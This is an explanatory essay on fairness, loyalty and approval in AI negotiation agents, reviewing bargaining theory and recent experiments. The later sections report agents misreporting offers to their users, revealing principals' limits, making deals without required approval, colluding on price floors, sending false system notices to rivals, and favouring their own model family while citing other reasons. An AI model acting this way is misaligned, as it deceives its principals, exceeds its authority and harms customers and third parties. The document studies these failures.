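Suppose A and B start with nothing and share 90 coins, each worth 1 to whoever gets it. A's index is 2 and B's is 1. The egalitarian rule gives A 60 coins and B 30. The utilitarian rule gives all 90 to B, because each coin adds 1 to the total if B gets it and ½ if A does. A high index therefore helps a party under the egalitarian rule and hurts it under the utilitarian rule, so an agent that learned the right indices could still favour the wrong party if it applied the wrong rule. Binmore believes that everyday fairness follows the egalitarian rule, which matches a pattern psychologists have found in experiments.

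These indices are a doubtful guide to what is right, because they reflect power. Binmore predicts that they will change over time until the fair outcome matches the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose A and B bargain over $100, and B's poverty makes it so cautious that its utility is the square root of its dollars. The Nash solution gives B about $33. On Binmore's theory, people will eventually regard $33 as B's fair share.

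Binmore accepts this, arguing that fairness evolved to balance power and not to replace it. Reformers have no neutral standard to appeal to, and people won't accept a change that seems unfair by their own customs. An agent therefore has good reason to learn the local standard so that it can predict which proposals people will accept. But if it also adopted that standard as its own goal, it would keep giving less to groups that have always received less.

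### Choosing a common unit

Kampik and colleagues make gains and losses comparable by design, using a shared scoring rule that turns consequences into numbers. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, explain when such a rule can justify adding utilities. Some change must raise each party's utility by the same amount whatever else is true, and anyone must be able to identify that change without knowing the parties' preferences. One minute less waiting could be such a change. The bottleneck example meets this condition for ordinary delays, since each unit of waiting lowers either vehicle's utility by 0.01. The condition would fail for an ambulance if the tenth minute of delay did more harm than the first, so designers would need a more complex unit.

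However, more than one unit may pass the test, and different units can lead to different choices. Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known rules are sums in different units. Multiplying utilities is one such rule, because it ranks outcomes in the same way as adding their logarithms. Another is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each party's utilities to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and then adds them. At the concert, Bach scores 1 + 0.03 = 1.03 and Mozart scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so this rule picks Mozart, whereas adding the original numbers picks Bach. The rescaling also gives someone who hardly cares about the choice the same range as someone who cares a great deal.

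Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between units requires further economic or moral reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that utility theory alone can't justify a comparison between people. A defender of shared scoring can accept both points and still prefer to choose the units openly, before anyone knows who will benefit. A road authority can publicly defend the rule that a minute counts the same for everyone, though a similar rule for enjoyment of Bach would be much harder to defend.

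### Avoiding the comparison

Agents that maximise the product of gains don't have to compare one party's gains or losses with another's, but they also ignore comparisons that are obvious. Suppose B is an ambulance that has just picked up a dying patient, so every gain and loss is a thousand times more important to B than before. Multiplying all of B's numbers by a thousand doesn't change which outcome has the largest product, so the agents would absurdly choose the same outcome as they would have without the patient.

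Supporters can reply that the product often matches people's sense of a good compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose between three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1, $101 and $101 for the three groups, and another cut it by $51 for each. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153) and the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201). When the sum and the product pointed to different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the larger product. The study also tested language models, now old, whose judgements often differed from people's.

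The choice of rule matters fairly often: when Moore and colleagues drew the outcomes at random, the sum and the product gave different answers in about 17% of scenarios. But the study doesn't show that agents can decide without comparing benefits across groups, because every group's benefit was already in the same unit, such as dollars or days. In the example above, people may also have chosen $51 each because they like equal shares or want to help the worst-off group.

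Agents could also use only each person's ranking of the options, as in an election. With two people and two concerts this produces a tie, but it may work better with many people and options. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) applies voting theory to AI systems that serve many people. It scores a policy for each person by the share of possible policies that person ranks below it.

### When well-meaning agents disagree about fairness

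Each of these answers has reasonable supporters, so different companies may build different ones into their agents. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that agents can then fail to cooperate even though all of them are trying to be fair. Researchers had mostly missed this problem because they tested agents in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation.

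Their simplest example is another choice of concerts. If A and B go to Bach together, A gets a utility of 4 and B gets 1. If they go to Stravinsky together, each gets 2, and if they go to separate concerts, each gets 0. These utilities are on a common scale, so A and B can compare them. A maximises total utility and goes to Bach (5 to 4), while B maximises the utility of the worse-off agent and goes to Stravinsky (2 to 1). Although both rules are impartial, the agents end up at separate concerts and each gets 0.

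A fair coin toss is one compromise, giving A 3 and B 1.5 on average. If lotteries are possible, it maximizes the product of the parties' expected payoffs, which is a third standard of fairness. It doesn't maximize the sum, which averages 4.5 instead of 5, or the worse-off party's payoff, which averages 1.5 instead of 2. If the payoffs were symmetric, with 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, the coin toss would be acceptable under every impartial rule.

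Stastny and colleagues tested the argument with agents that learn by trial and error in four small games. Two games had a single cooperative outcome, and two had several that favoured different players. The researchers compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. In the first two games, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the other two, they did slightly worse if they followed the same idea of fairness and much worse if they followed different ones. The scoring was generous because it gave full marks to any outcome that was best by at least one of the rules in use.

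In one game, two players moved around a grid and could collect some coins only together, which benefited one player more than the other. An agent that disliked inequality expected the disadvantaged player to take an extra coin now and then to make up for this. An agent that maximised the players' total reward mistook this for a betrayal and retaliated.

The proposed remedy is to give each agent a list of acceptable ideas of fairness instead of a single one. The agent starts with one idea and picks again from the list if its partner seems to be following another idea on it. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the ideas on its list. In the concert game, agents like this failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common.

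This flexibility can put an agent at a disadvantage. If A would accept either rule and B insists on helping the worst-off, they will always end up at Stravinsky, and A gets 2 instead of 4. Each company therefore has a reason to build an agent that insists on the rule that favours it, but if both companies do this, both agents get nothing. The companies may not notice that they are being selfish, since A's company can sincerely believe in maximising the sum, which happens to favour A.

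Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could discuss which principles a fair rule should satisfy. That might narrow the disagreement, but each of the four rules they compare fails at least one of the usual tests. Maximizing the total utility or the utility of the worst-off party can lead to a different outcome when somebody rescales their utilities. Under Nash's rule, improving the available options can leave a party worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, avoids both problems, but its outcome can change when an option nobody would have chosen is removed.

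The experiment used simple agents that knew each other's payoffs, so it doesn't show how often language-model agents fail in this way. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gives some evidence that different kinds of negotiator follow different norms. People made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and programs based on probability theory often held out for more. Their total gains could look similar even when they behaved quite differently, so a company that checked only the totals might not discover a clash of norms until its agent met a different kind of partner.

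### What a veto adds

The acceptability rules in Kampik and colleagues' design work like vetoes. If a joint action breaks one party's rule, no gain to the others can make up for it. Using vetoes also takes less information than adding up gains and losses, because the agents need to know only which outcomes exceed each party's limit, not how one party's suffering compares with another's. *Social Choice Theory* describes a similar rule for measuring poverty, which counts the people below a line without comparing how far below it they are.

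A veto is therefore a useful safeguard when the comparison might be wrong. If A exaggerates by claiming that Bach is worth 600, the sum will strongly favour Bach, but B's veto would still hold. Nash's solution already lets each party veto any outcome that gives them less than the disagreement point, and acceptability rules can set a higher minimum.

Agents can also check such limits while they negotiate, instead of relying on what they learned in training. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that this is necessary because training alone can't reliably make agents bargain fairly. It cites one study in which training for reward destroyed the balance between two sides, and another in which better-designed training nearly restored it. This evidence supports using a check as a backup more than it shows that training must fail.

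### Deadlock and leverage

The more parties have a veto, the less likely they are to agree. If each party independently accepts four out of five options, two parties will both accept 64% of them, ten parties will all accept 11%, and thirty parties will all accept only about 0.1%. Kampik and colleagues assume that at least one acceptable joint action exists, and they give unacceptable actions the same empty value as impossible ones.

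If that assumption fails, the agents have no way to choose the least bad outcome. Suppose each vehicle has a rule against letting the other go first. All four joint actions are then unacceptable, but one of them will happen, and a standstill is much better than a crash. The agents therefore also need to rank unacceptable outcomes or have a safe default, such as stopping.

Giving people the final say over their own affairs can also lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists, Economists and Calculators* describes Sen's proof that such rights can conflict with the principle of choosing what everyone prefers. For example, A and B have one ticket to a scandalous opera. A would prefer that nobody went, but would rather go than let B go. B would like to go, but would like it even more if A went and was shocked.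 If each decides only about their own attendance, A stays at home and B goes, although both would have preferred A to go. They could avoid this by agreeing to waive their rights, provided each can trust the other to keep the agreement.

A party can also use a veto to bargain for a larger share. Suppose A and B have to split $100, get nothing if they fail to agree, and would normally settle on $50 each. If A declares that anything below $80 is unacceptable, the best remaining split by the product rule is $80 for A and $20 for B. If B then declares that it won't accept less than $30, no acceptable split remains and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues found the same reward for stubbornness. A false veto is even simpler than a false utility, because a party only has to call an outcome unacceptable.

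A platform could reduce this temptation by setting the acceptability rules in advance and tying them to facts that others can check. A could then block the Stravinsky concert by showing that the venue has banned it, but B couldn't block Bach just by saying that the music is unbearable. This would leave B unprotected from a harm that only B can feel.

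## Who may make concessions on someone else's behalf?

A person who gives up Bach so that a friend can hear Mozart sacrifices their own preference, but an agent that makes the same concession while booking tickets for someone gives up the concert its principal preferred. The principal may never learn that Bach was available.

A concession needs no special defence when it leaves the agent's principal better off, as when the agent accepts a later delivery date to get a lower price. Concessions are harder to justify when the agent takes less than it could get because the other side has more to lose.

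A principal may have good reason to authorise such concessions in advance. At the bottleneck, the slower vehicle gets 0.9 if it waits, and the faster one gets 0.8 if it waits. An owner whose vehicles are the slower one half the time averages 0.95 if the slower vehicle always waits, and 0.9 if the faster one does. Each time this owner's vehicle waits, it follows a policy that benefits the owner overall. But an owner who runs only slow lorries would always wait and get 0.9. That owner would do better with a coin toss, which averages 0.95, so an agent can't assume that every principal would agree.

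### Loyalty and fair dealing

The law has long dealt with people who negotiate for others. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes five duties from the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its authority, keep confidences, be candid and be diligent. By this standard, an agent may not be generous with the principal's money without permission.

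Loyalty is also practical, because people will tell an agent their limits and deadlines only if they believe it is on their side. And if each side has a loyal agent, neither needs the other's agent to protect its interests, just as opposing parties in a lawsuit each rely on their own lawyer.

In "AI Loyalty" (2020), Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued that AI systems should put their users' interests first and make conflicts of interest visible. Their main concern was assistants that quietly favour the company that made them, as most models did in Wu and colleagues' tests with sponsored products. This kind of loyalty is easy to combine with fairness to the other side, because neither the buyer nor the seller benefits when an agent serves its maker.

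One argument for fair dealing is that the comparison with lawyers is weak, because the other side may have a much weaker agent and other affected parties may have none. A company can also use one agent in millions of negotiations, so a habit that costs each opponent a few dollars can add up to a lot of money.

The two positions agree that loyalty doesn't justify lying, since a human agent who defrauds a buyer is liable even if the principal ordered the fraud. They disagree about whether an agent should ever take less than it could honestly get.

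AI developers have to take some position on this. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to help both society and the people Claude works for, its principals, without deceiving anyone. Anthropic compares Claude to a good professional, who stays within the authority the principal has given and doesn't harm or deceive third parties on the principal's behalf. People who aren't Claude's principals can't give it orders, but it should still treat them decently. The other side of a negotiation can therefore expect Claude to be honest and considerate, but not to offer them a favourable price.

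OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more emphasis on whose instructions count. The October 2025 version warns that a third party might mislead the assistant, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a website. The assistant should therefore follow a chain of command, in which the other side of a negotiation has no authority. OpenAI also wants limits agreed before long unsupervised tasks, such as how much the assistant may spend, how it may affect third parties and when it must stop for approval.

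Under either set of rules, an agent should ignore an order from the other side to accept a lower price. Neither company says how much of its principal's gain an agent may give up to spare the other side a larger loss.

### A market without approvals

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows what can happen when agents negotiate without asking anyone. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then had a week to trade with one another on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with a budget of $100 each. The agents never went back to their principals for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the real goods. (Anthropic says that this isn't how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.)

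Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. By comparing sales of the same item, Anthropic estimated that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These are large differences for items with a median price of $12.

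The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out near 4, but another measure gave a similar result. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku, although they could see the results of all four markets when they chose.

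This is a problem for the comparison with lawyers, because people who don't know the other side has a better representative have no reason to look for a better one themselves. A rule against lying wouldn't have closed the gap in prices, because Opus didn't need to deceive anyone to get a better one. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

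To protect the weaker side, Opus would have had to accept a worse deal for its own principal. A marketplace could instead give both sides equally capable agents, as Anthropic did in two of the markets. This would reduce the difference without requiring any agent to be disloyal.

Principals' instructions about how hard to bargain had little effect on the results. One employee wanted to seem nice to coworkers and not like "a haggler", while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions earned about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

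This suggests that giving an agent a specific price works better than telling it what attitude to take, although the people who asked for more may simply have owned better things. Someone who wants to be generous to coworkers should probably tell the agent the lowest price it may accept, not just tell it to be nice.

### Knowing what the principal would miss

One employee's agent in Project Deal bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. The agent had inferred the employee's taste correctly but lacked the information that they already had that snowboard. An agent missing such information can also give away something its principal wanted to keep.

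Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents predict their principals' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books to each other and arranged swaps. Each employee also ranked ten books so Anthropic could compare that ranking with the agent's.

The agent and its principal agreed on which of two books was better for 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent typically judged about five more pairs correctly than it would have by guessing. An agent that knows this little could easily give up the book its principal wanted most.

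Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about their principals. When the researchers repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did, as in Project Deal. But an agent that negotiates better still lacks information about which books its principal likes, so it should ask more questions before it trades away anything important.

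### When the agent has to ask

A principal can specify which offers an agent may accept on its own, which it must ask about, and which it must refuse. For example, a tenant trying to recover a deposit might let an agent accept $900 or more, but tell it to ask about offers between $700 and $900 and refuse anything lower.

Liu built SovereignNegotiation-Bench to test whether agents respect limits like these. It has 1,764 scenarios, including refunds, medical bills and private sales. The agent needs the principal's consent to share some documents. In 30% of scenarios, the principal tightens the limit during the negotiation. In 10%, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away. The principal and the other side are both programs with fixed rules, so it is possible to check mechanically whether an agent has overstepped.

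An agent succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without breaking the principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. A simple program that Liu wrote for comparison succeeded in 92% of test scenarios, while the 17 language models succeeded in 6% to 75%. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% violated at least one of these duties, so a high deal rate is poor evidence that an agent is serving its principal.

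Many agents revealed their principal's limit, in 2% to 80% of episodes depending on the model. In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent, which ran on the best-scoring model, asked for $165 but threatened to file a formal complaint only if the provider offered less than $145. The provider then paid $145.

Agents also made agreements or shared protected documents without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes. When the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the agreements made afterward met the old limit but not the new one.

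Liu ran only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and gave them little or no extended reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents in late 2026. The simulated opponent also exploited disclosures more aggressively than current language models usually do.

Liu's rules are a problem for the first view of empathic agents. In Kampik and colleagues' prototype, the advertiser's agent and the user's agent send each other their utilities. An agent that revealed its principal's limit this way would fail Liu's test. An empathic agent therefore needs permission both to share information and to make concessions.

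The permission can be narrow. The tenant might allow the agent to say that a good reference is worth more than the last $50 of the deposit. That would help the landlord make an offer that suits them both, without revealing that the tenant would accept $700.

Software can enforce some of these limits. Liu gave one model a check that blocked binding actions without the necessary approval. This stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but the model kept revealing confidential information because the check didn't cover the model's messages.

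### What an approval is worth

A principal can give meaningful approval only if the agent describes the offer accurately. Pan, Lyu and colleagues studied this in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), with eight models playing seven negotiation games. In some games, the agent received its user's preferences in writing and worked alone. In others, it could consult a user, played by another language model, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. They also tested users who were less involved.

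| User's role | Average change in payout | Games with misconduct towards the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only passive replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Takes part at the start, then gives passive replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

Payouts rose with the user's involvement, at least partly because the agents bargained harder. They usually made smaller concessions, and more often presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand (17% of games, up from 3%). One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

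Average payouts rose most in two games about a single amount of money, where a better price for one side is worse for the other. They hardly changed in two games where both sides could gain by trading goods they valued differently. Involving the user therefore seems to have helped agents win a larger share more than it helped them find joint solutions.

Misconduct towards the other side, mostly inaccurate statements about the negotiation, occurred in 2.6% of games without a user and 5.5% of games with a fully involved one. Misconduct towards the agent's own user was more common and mostly involved misreporting. In one game, an agent pushed its user to accept a price by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to go lower. In another, an agent promised its user a counteroffer, but accepted the existing offer and blamed "the system". Such misconduct didn't lead to higher payouts.

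With a fully involved user, GPT-5.6 Terra misbehaved towards the user in 1.6% of games and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 50%. The users were simulated, so real ones might react differently, and a language model judged what counted as misconduct. Even so, asking the principal is a weak safeguard if the agent can misdescribe the offer. A negotiation platform could reduce this risk by showing the principal the other side's actual offer next to the agent's summary.

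Even an accurate agent can sway a decision by recommending an option. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly selected which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If experts defer this often, a tenant's approval of a settlement may show little more than that the agent recommended it.

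### Advising or acting

Asking for approval takes time, and people may reject good proposals. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choose Your Agent* with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person knew only what the chips were worth to them and earned a bonus for increasing the total value of their own chips.

Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested moves that the player could change, a coach commented on moves the player had planned, and a delegate made moves without needing the player's approval. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose each turn whether to use the help.

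When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI help. But the delegate seemed to produce the best results. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the greatest possible gain. Access to a delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

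The delegate's advantage is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). The time limit may also have favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to propose a trade, and the model took about ten of those seconds, which left players less time to consider the adviser's suggestions.

Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did better because nobody could edit its proposals. Players with an adviser changed 29% of the proposals they requested, and they reduced the size of a trade more often than they increased it. People playing without AI also tended to make cautious trades that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip.

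These edits are mistakes only if the goal is to get the most valuable chips. Someone trading with a neighbour might reasonably prefer an even swap to a more profitable one. A principal has the right to make that choice, and a delegate that ignored it would exceed its authority even if it got a better deal.

Zhu and colleagues suggest giving users a short period to veto a deal before it takes effect. They didn't test this, and warn that users who feel they must check everything would lose much of the benefit of delegating. A veto period might work well for a book swap, where a mistake does little harm. For a large purchase, an agent should wait for a clear yes, because silence may only mean that the user hasn't seen the message.

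### A concession budget

A delivery company could set limits on the concessions its agent may make. It might let the agent delay a van by up to 30 minutes a day when a rival would lose more by waiting, require it to ask before delaying a van longer, and forbid it to delay vans carrying medicine. The agent could then give way quickly in ordinary cases without asking the company first.

A budget limits how much an agent can give up without its principal's permission, which a concern weight alone does not do. At λ = ½, with both sides' losses measured in dollars, an agent would give up $900 of its principal's money to save the other side $901. With a $20 budget, it would need permission to give up that much, however large the other side's loss.

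The agent should also record what it gave up, what it expected the other side to lose without the concession, and which permission it relied on. If the company found that its vans had spent nine hours in a month waiting for a rival's vans, while the rival's had spent one hour waiting for its vans, it could check whether the rival had exaggerated its needs or ask for more concessions in return. The platform should store the original offers, since an agent that misreports a deal to its user may also misreport it in the record.

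A record of the agent's own negotiations can't show what a better agent would have achieved. In Project Deal, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The seller would need to see what similar bikes had sold for to suspect that $38 was too low.

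## Whose welfare counts?

An agent can respect its principal's limits, report honestly and reach a deal that both sides like, and still leave somebody else worse off. In a simple example from Anthropic, three to eight agents acted as sellers competing on price. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on price floors.

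When the researchers then removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what everyone charged. This matters legally because competition authorities can prosecute an agreement much more easily than a habit of watching rivals' prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a wider concern among regulators and researchers that automated pricing can keep prices high even if firms never communicate.

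The price matching is weaker evidence of collusion than the price floors are. Fierce competition also leads sellers with identical costs to charge the same price, because each undercuts the others until nobody can go lower. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but gives no price levels or buyers' losses, so the harm to buyers is an inference. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that studies in this field typically use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Shops with different costs and different models may find it harder to settle on a common price.

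### A good deal for everyone at the table

Suppose the wholesale price is $10, and ten customers each want one item. The first values it at $11, the second at $12, and so on up to $20. Each customer buys if the price is no higher than that value. Competition would push the price down to about $10, but the sellers agree on $15.

| | Price of $10 | Price of $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy | 10 | 6 |
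| Customers' total gain | $55 | $15 |
| Sellers' total profit | $0 | $30 |
| Everyone's total | $55 | $45 |

The customers lose $40. The sellers get $30 of that, and nobody gets the other $10, because four customers who would have gained from buying at $10 no longer buy.

If only the sellers count, $15 is an excellent joint solution. It is a Pareto improvement over a price war, and no other price would earn them more. With two identical sellers, Nash's rule would recommend it too. The agents have to count the customers as well, because making the sellers more considerate of each other wouldn't help the customers. Two sellers who gave each other's profit the same weight as their own (λ = ½) would both try to maximise their combined profit, as a cartel does.

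### Counting people who are absent

Human negotiators also neglect outsiders. The Harvard professor Max Bazerman calls this "parasitic value creation", and the Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking* gives an example from his work. The drug company Merck sold two slow-selling but effective cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, and kept making them under contract. Ovation then raised the prices at least tenfold. The sale benefited both companies and spared Merck the bad publicity of raising the prices itself.

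Bazerman and colleagues based an experiment on this case. People were more forgiving of a price rise that followed a sale than of a much smaller direct one. But people who saw both versions side by side recognised the problem with the indirect one. An agent that learned what is acceptable from people's reactions to single deals could therefore learn to overlook this kind of harm. It would do better to compare how outsiders fare under each deal with how they would have fared without it.

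Bazerman's test is whether a deal produces a net gain for society. The $15 price fails, since the total falls by $10. The test sensibly allows some people to lose, since almost any deal disappoints a competitor. But a route would also pass if each day it saved two delivery companies $1,000 and deprived the residents of one street of $900 worth of sleep. To protect the residents, the agents would also need an acceptability rule on the residents' behalf, or a duty to compensate them.

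Even the simple test is hard for an agent to apply. The agent has to work out who will be affected, estimate their losses without asking them, and express those losses in the same unit as the negotiators' gains. A seller's agent may have sales records that show how many customers a higher price would drive away, but a delivery agent has no comparable data on lost sleep. Small losses are also easy to miss when many people share them. If a price floor costs a million customers one cent each, they lose $10,000 in total, but none of them has much reason to complain.

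Giving the customers their own agents would help only if those agents were good enough. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study of online markets in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents. The platforms and sellers had no explicit agreement, but together they harmed the customers.

A selling agent that refuses to join a price floor also gives up profit that its principal might have wanted. The agent can refuse on legal grounds where price-fixing is illegal. But if the harm is legal, as with the vans, the principal's concession budget would have to cover concessions to strangers as well as to rivals.

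### How AI agents treat one another

So far, an agent's utility function has represented the interests of the person or company behind it. The agent itself would also be an affected party if things could go well or badly for it. People disagree about whether they can, but some agents already act as if things can go well or badly for other agents.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this behaviour in five models. They define welfare regard as an agent's tendency to weigh the good or harm it might do to possible welfare subjects for their own sake, not because they are useful to somebody. A welfare subject is anything for which life can go better or worse. Such regard might aim at giving another agent better experiences or at satisfying its preferences. The researchers didn't try to separate these aims, because sharing resources with a stuck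 agent could serve either.

They used seven settings. In one, a model managed a subagent that kept getting insulted by its code reviewer, a scripted bot. In another, two agents needed the same computing queue. The table covers six of the settings. It gives the percentage of sessions in which each model helped, except in the row on computing jobs, which gives the share of its own jobs that each model gave up.

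| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts an insulted subagent | 69 | 16 | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| Comforts or praises a struggling peer | 15 | 5 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| Offers to help that peer | 3 | 3 | 29 | 0 | 12 |
| Gives up its own computing jobs | 19 | 23 | 16 | 34 | 18 |
| Gives a peer some software-testing capacity | 36 | 95 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
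| Gives a peer part of its budget | 26 | 3 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Steps in when one agent abuses another | 68 | 24 | 62 | 97 | 56 |

In the seventh setting, a user asked the model to design an experiment that might be bad for the AI system being studied. Opus 4.8 took the most precautions. In 29% of the experiments that set the subject an impossible task, it let the subject quit, and in 15% it wrote a message to send afterwards that explained the experiment and thanked the subject.

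Averaged over all the measures, Opus 4.8 showed welfare regard 38% of the time and the other models 27% to 32%. (All three researchers list Anthropic as an affiliation, and two were in its fellows programme.) That average isn't a good basis for ranking the models, because it combines kind words with real sacrifices. Opus 4.8 was the most likely to comfort a subagent but by far the least likely to share testing capacity, although it could have cleared the peer's whole backlog with 12,000 units, giving up only one and a half of its six batches of work. Grok scored zeros because it got stuck posting idle status messages and hardly reacted to the peer, not because it was indifferent.

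### Favouring one's own model family

In the budget test, two agents bought supplies for the same department. One had $12,382, just enough for the six items on its list. The other had no money and needed eight items costing $1,987 in total. The first agent could pay for all eight by giving up one of its own items.

Cassel and colleagues ran a version in which Opus 4.8 always held the money. The other agent was either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the researchers varied the name that the first agent saw.

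| Model actually running the other agent | Shown as Opus 4.8 | Shown as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | gave in 59% of sessions | gave in 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | gave in 51% | gave in 26% |

The name Opus saw had a large effect on whether it gave, but the model behind the name had no detectable effect. Across both models, Opus gave in 55% of sessions when it saw its own name and in 21% when it saw the other name.

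Opus usually didn't mention the other agent's name when explaining its decisions. It usually cited efficiency when it shared money with an agent labelled as Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it kept the money from an agent with another label. Either explanation sounds reasonable in a single negotiation, so to detect the bias, an auditor would have to compare many negotiations that differed only in the name. An agent could also get better terms by falsely claiming to be a Claude model.

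Cassel and colleagues found that Opus favoured its own family in five of the seven settings, although one of those gaps nearly vanished when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini offered to help a struggling Gemini in 60% of sessions and other models in 21%. The five models didn't all share this tendency. Grok gave less to other Groks, perhaps because those Groks seldom asked for anything.

An AI agent that favors some agents over others can harm the people those agents represent. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent gives better credit terms to customers represented by Claude than to those represented by GPT. Two people with the same income would then get different loans because they picked different assistants. This is a reason to remove the bias even if no AI system has any welfare.

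### Distress, cost and size

In a separate test, Opus had to choose between finishing its own task and replying to an agent that was struggling with a mathematical proof. Cassel and colleagues varied only how upset the other agent sounded. When that agent wrote that the proof was "just not clicking", Opus replied in one of 150 trials. When it wrote that it had been stuck for hours and was getting "pretty frustrated", Opus replied in 95% of trials, and at the most extreme level of distress Opus always replied.

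Responding to distress is part of caring about anyone, but such a sharp jump would be easy to exploit. An agent that wanted help would only have to sound desperate, and nobody could check whether it was. In the study's computing-queue setting, agents running on Gemini did try to deceive others, sending ten false system notices that told the other agent to cancel its jobs. The recipients generally weren't deceived.

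Opus was also sometimes less likely to help an agent when helping meant neglecting more of its other work. In a monitoring task, it read a conversation in which one agent abused another, and could either step in or let it continue. Stepping in meant leaving other conversations unreviewed. In three of the six conversations tested, Opus always stepped in when this left at most one other conversation unreviewed, but it did so in 68% of trials when it left ten, 48% when it left 30 and 18% when it left 200. In the other three, Opus stepped in at least 80% of the time, however many were left unreviewed.

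This is roughly what we would want from an agent that weighs different parties' interests against each other. Its sensitivity to size is harder to judge. When Opus designed experiments on 66 other models, it voiced more concern for those with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models' capability made no further difference. In one case, Opus reasoned that lying to a very small model "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Size may correlate with whatever makes welfare possible, but nobody has shown that it does.

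The agent's job description could matter more than any of this. In the testing-capacity setting, Opus nearly always shared when its instructions made it responsible for dividing capacity between the agents, and almost never when it was responsible for its own service. So whoever writes the instructions can largely decide how considerate the agent will be.

### Motives, and what is good for a model

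None of these tests shows why the models behaved as they did. Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that a model might simply avoid anything that resembles harm, follow human manners, or extend its usual helpfulness to whoever is present. In 91% of the sessions in which a manager comforted its subagent, the manager also told it to ignore the insults, which would help get the work done too. The subagent was also instructed to say how the treatment affected it, so its distress wasn't spontaneous.

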